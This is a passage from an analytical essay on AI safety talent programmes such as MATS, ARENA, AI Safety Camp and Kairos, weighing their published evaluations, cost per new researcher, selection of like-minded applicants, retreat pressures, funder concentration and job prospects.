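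The MATS research fellowship and AI Safety Camp give people a supervisor for a limited time. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. AI Safety Camp forms small teams that work with a research mentor on a project for a few weeks and write it up. ARENA, a five-week course in London, instead teaches the programming and machine learning skills that safety research requires. Participants work in pairs on exercises such as building a small language model from scratch, and finish with a project of their own.

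Retreats are shorter and usually reach people earlier. The Global Challenges Project (2024) planned six three-day student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Each workshop typically has 20 to 35 students, who pay $35 for meals and accommodation, according to the project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs an older and much more expensive kind of retreat. Its workshops teach reasoning techniques over four and a half days and cost between $1,900 and $4,900, depending on income. CFAR also interviews applicants. In the late 2010s it ran workshops on AI risk for programmers with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. When people pay a high price, the organiser learns that they value the event, but the price also keeps out students who can't pay and have no one to pay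 for them. Filling a workshop at $35 a ticket is weak evidence that it is worth its cost.

### What the published evaluations measured

ARENA publishes a report after every course. For its eighth, in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and 27 people started, one of whom left partway through. The report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The second is more likely, because the report mentions eight people who could not come in addition to the 27 who started. All 26 who finished answered surveys before and after the course.

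On the last day, six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so ARENA cannot take credit for those jobs. Six others were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications came directly from being at the course. ARENA calls the overall results "an exceptional return." The two applications are the best evidence for that, but neither had yet led to a job, and a survey on the last day is too early to measure employment.

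Participants gave the course 8.8 out of 10 for enjoyment. ARENA reported 8.9 for its sixth course and 9.7 for its seventh. Enjoyment scores are not much help to a funder when every course scores this highly.

A better question on the survey was how long people would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, for material that took four weeks to teach. Participants thought they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but 1.3 weeks for the material on testing language models. An organiser could use these figures to decide which week's material to rewrite or leave for home study.

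Many people would never have finished ARENA's material alone. TARA teaches it in a part-time course on Saturdays, and TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants put their chance of finishing it alone at 41.8 per cent on average. Only 19 people answered, and they had just finished a course they probably felt grateful for. But one of ARENA's participants also said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen."

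MATS has followed people for longer. An analysis of a survey from late 2025 by MATS covers 123 former fellows who chose to respond, and breaks down the results for 106 of them. In every cohort, at least 83 per cent of those who responded worked at an AI safety organisation. However, the analysis lists 94 per cent of the latest cohort as working at one of these and 100 per cent at a leading AI company, so either nearly everyone was counted in both categories or the categories are wrong. According to the analysis, fellows named connections and credentials more often than skills, though "increased research/technical skill" ranks first in its table, with 32 mentions.

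One MATS cohort shows how much survey results can depend on who responds. In December 2024 MATS reported on 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension of the programme. About 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations, a third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were in PhD programmes, and 17 per cent had no job yet. In the later survey, this was the most recent cohort for only four people, all of whom worked at an AI safety organisation. Some of the other 32 may have found such jobs by then, but the four who responded are a poor guide to how many.

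Kairos runs several programmes and took over the Global Challenges Project's workshops in 2026. Rather than rely on survey responses, Kairos (2026) had an AI agent search for former participants, then checked each result by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time AI safety jobs. Kairos believes that a large fraction of them would not be there without its programmes, partly because many had no contact with any other programmes.

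| | ARENA | MATS | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 571 applied and 26 finished in summer 2026 | About 2,200 applied and 120 received offers for summer 2026 | About 30 people at each workshop; over 500 expected in its largest programme |
| Length | 5 weeks | A summer | 3 days for a workshop |
| Cost | No figure found | No figure found | $50 million over two years for all its work |
| Who was counted | All 26 who finished | 123 former fellows who chose to respond | Former participants of all its programmes |
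| Later employment | 6 jobs, all arranged before the course | 83 to 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations | About 80 people in full-time jobs |
| Comparison group | None | None | None |

Kairos could easily get a comparison group by having the same agent look up the applicants it narrowly rejected. MATS is in an even better position to do this, with about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, according to its own analysis of its selection process. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors rated only the people admitted, so this result understates the test's value. Still, if MATS can barely tell applicants near the cut-off apart, it would lose little by choosing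 among them at random, and it could then measure the fellowship's effect by comparing those it admitted with those it didn't.

### What one new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp has published enough figures to estimate the cost of bringing one more person into the field, which is the cost per participant divided by the share of participants who would not otherwise have entered. The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* in time for a 2024 fundraising campaign. They proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb Research assumed about 100 participants, so the cost would be $600 to $3,000 per participant.

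To estimate the share, Arb Research looked up 101 people from three earlier camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it. The evaluators excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, and they settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. They also surveyed participants from all the camps, and four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp was pivotal for no one else, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

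| Share who would not otherwise have entered | At $600 per participant | At $3,000 per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (high) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 per cent | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6 per cent (low) | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The highest cost is about thirty times the lowest. Arb Research's summary gives $12,000 to $30,000, the middle of its own range, and AI Safety Camp quoted those numbers when it asked for donations. It estimated that an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. A new researcher at $30,000 costs less than half of that, but $187,500 would pay an existing one for more than two years.

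Even the low share may be too high. People apply to the camp because they are already interested, and nobody checked how many rejected applicants went on to publish. The estimate also combines the results of three online camps with a budget for later ones. If someone would have entered the field two years later without the camp, the camp added two years of research, not a whole career. But counting publications leaves out people who took useful jobs that did not involve writing papers.

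A funder can also start with a target cost per recruit and work out how many students must change careers to meet it. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) records a grant of $496,000 for student workshops. If this paid for the six workshops planned for 2025, with 120 to 210 students in all, each place cost about $2,400 to $4,100. To bring people in for $30,000 each, the workshops would have to change the careers of 8 to 14 per cent of students, or two to four in a group of thirty. Kairos calls short workshops among the most effective ways of getting people who already know about AI safety to work on it full-time, but has not published a comparable figure.

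### Choosing people who already agree

One of ARENA's main selection criteria is how likely applicants are to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, and it advertises mostly to people who already know about the field. MATS scores applicants on how well their theory of change, meaning their account of how their work would reduce risk, fits its own aims. It also found that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. The Global Challenges Project invites students to "meet like-minded peers." Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, but someone who meets all these criteria has probably spent a good deal of time with people who share the field's assumptions.

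The organisers have a good reason to screen applicants, because the skills ARENA teaches are equally useful for making AI more powerful. In its 2024 survey of former fellows, MATS found three working on AI capabilities. In a comment on Kairos's announcement, one reader worried that training more safety researchers could let AI companies move faster. Another, who runs a student group, replied that safety has so few researchers that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it.

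But people can care about the risks without accepting a particular view of them. An organiser could ask applicants for the best argument against their own proposal and score how well they make it. That would favour people who understand the disagreements, including some who hold the opposing view.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a broader criticism in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community," with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. People who take up these ideas go on to produce the forecasts and papers that attract the next recruits.

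Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads its books, follows its online forums and takes a job at an AI company. They studied forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but not retreats, so the study is only indirect evidence about retreats. Its account of how the community keeps itself going also does not show that the community's conclusions are wrong. ARPA's students absorbed a vision from their elders too, but they could build a system and see whether it worked. Someone who predicts a catastrophe from future AI cannot test the whole prediction that way, so it matters more who checks the reasoning.

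There is some evidence that outsiders do little of the checking in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie was the only person rating the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. To counter the field's closed circles, he proposes a code of practice with eight principles, one of which is independent verification. A student programme could easily try this by having one team spend a week trying to reproduce another team's result.

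*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with the harms of present systems. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly half expected if the fields were equally large and people chose partners at random. Some of this gap is normal, because specialists in any subject tend to work with each other. Ethics researchers, like safety researchers, worked mostly within their own field. A few authors provided most of the links between the fields.

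Most of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two groups had similar goals. One had trouble meeting specialists in human-centred AI. Others valued conferences that include both fields but felt that safety still dominated them because "the safety groups have money and presence." If the obstacle is mainly access, a retreat can help by inviting two ethics researchers to a workshop of thirty, which costs little, provided they teach a session and are not there just for balance.

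### Pressure at retreats

The remote lodge at Alta kept people together who already had laboratories and reputations. At a student retreat, undergraduates who are still choosing a career stay with enthusiastic hosts, far from friends who might disagree. The hosts pay for nearly everything and may know who is hiring. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former member of Columbia University's effective altruism group argues that retreats can be manipulative and that student groups reason poorly. The author admits that the tone is aggressive and that their knowledge of other universities' groups comes only from conversations with organisers of those groups. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* adds that recruiting as many students as possible drives away the people who think most carefully. If so, organisers won't detect the problem by surveying those who stayed.

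Kairos reports that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and mentions people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs, moves it calls "highly risky." These moves may be right for some participants, but the participants bear the risk, while the programme can count each move as a success.

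People inside the field share some of these concerns. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who skim the readings, notice that they are confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway. It objects that people who hold a belief for bad reasons are likely to do useless research. ARENA says it is equally useful for participants to discover that AI safety is the wrong field for them, although only one of its 26 participants had no plans to work in it by the end.

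MATS keeps the staff who support fellows separate from those who evaluate them, so that fellows can raise problems they would not take to a mentor. Retreat organisers could similarly ensure that nobody who hands out grants or jobs also advises students about their careers. They could also ask for no commitments during the retreat and contact everyone a month later, because students make better decisions after they have had time at home to talk to their families and supervisors.

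### A few funders

Kairos's $50 million comes entirely from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. ARENA also thanks the foundation for its support. The Global Challenges Project received $441,000 from the foundation in early 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* (2024), before the larger grant that November. When Open Philanthropy stopped funding university AI safety groups directly, it passed most of them on to Kairos, where they now apply for money that still comes from the foundation. Kairos also credits the foundation's staff with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans.

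Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that such ties, along with friendships and romances between people at funders, nonprofits and AI companies, can make groupthink look like truth. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which shows how widely it funds the field and that it tolerates criticism. The article also explains why people accept the closeness. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn said that three months at the frontier of AI was "like three years in the rest of the world."

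AI Safety Camp had no large backer. While 130 people were working on its 26 projects, the organisers warned that the camp would probably close. They were looking for $28,000 to run even a minimal version the following year, and donors had offered $7,000. A single large funder can support good work quickly, as ARPA did, but if it loses interest in a programme, other funders may be too small to take over. The large funder could reduce this risk by giving part of its budget to an independent panel that can support programmes the funder has turned down.

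FLI, another funder, believes that fellows who go to work for a company racing to build AGI, even on a safety team, do more harm than good unless the company pushes for strong binding regulation. Fellows who take such a job within two years must agree to give half their pay to charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of such employers. MATS, by contrast, reports jobs at leading AI companies among its fellows' outcomes. A funder comparing the two programmes by employment would have to decide whether those jobs count as successes.

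### Jobs at the end

ARPA's students could go back to their laboratories after Allerton House and finish their degrees, but a newcomer who completes an AI safety course may have no job to go to. At the end of ARENA's latest course, 14 of the 26 participants were applying for jobs in the field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that employers had become so selective that promising candidates could not get in. AI was making this worse by raising the standard of work that candidates had to offer.

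Kairos replies that the field is short of a different kind of person. In April 2026 it argued that the biggest gap was in generalists, who can run projects and organisations, and it has since advertised ten posts of its own with salaries starting at $105,000. More generalists could start organisations that employ researchers. But when recruiters mainly need more recruiters, the field can grow without much research getting done. *Now What* points out that if everyone in the field recruited others, nobody would do the work itself.

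Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of their student group took up AI safety roles in one academic year. They call it an outlier year, so other groups should not plan on matching it.

Organisers can at least avoid training many more people than employers will hire. Before setting the size of a course, they could ask ten likely employers how many people they expect to hire in the next year and what skills those people will need. They could also publish what happened to everyone in the previous group, including those still looking for work, so that applicants know the odds before they leave a job. A funder with money for thirty places could pay for twenty and spend the rest on six-month research grants to support the best graduates while they look for work.
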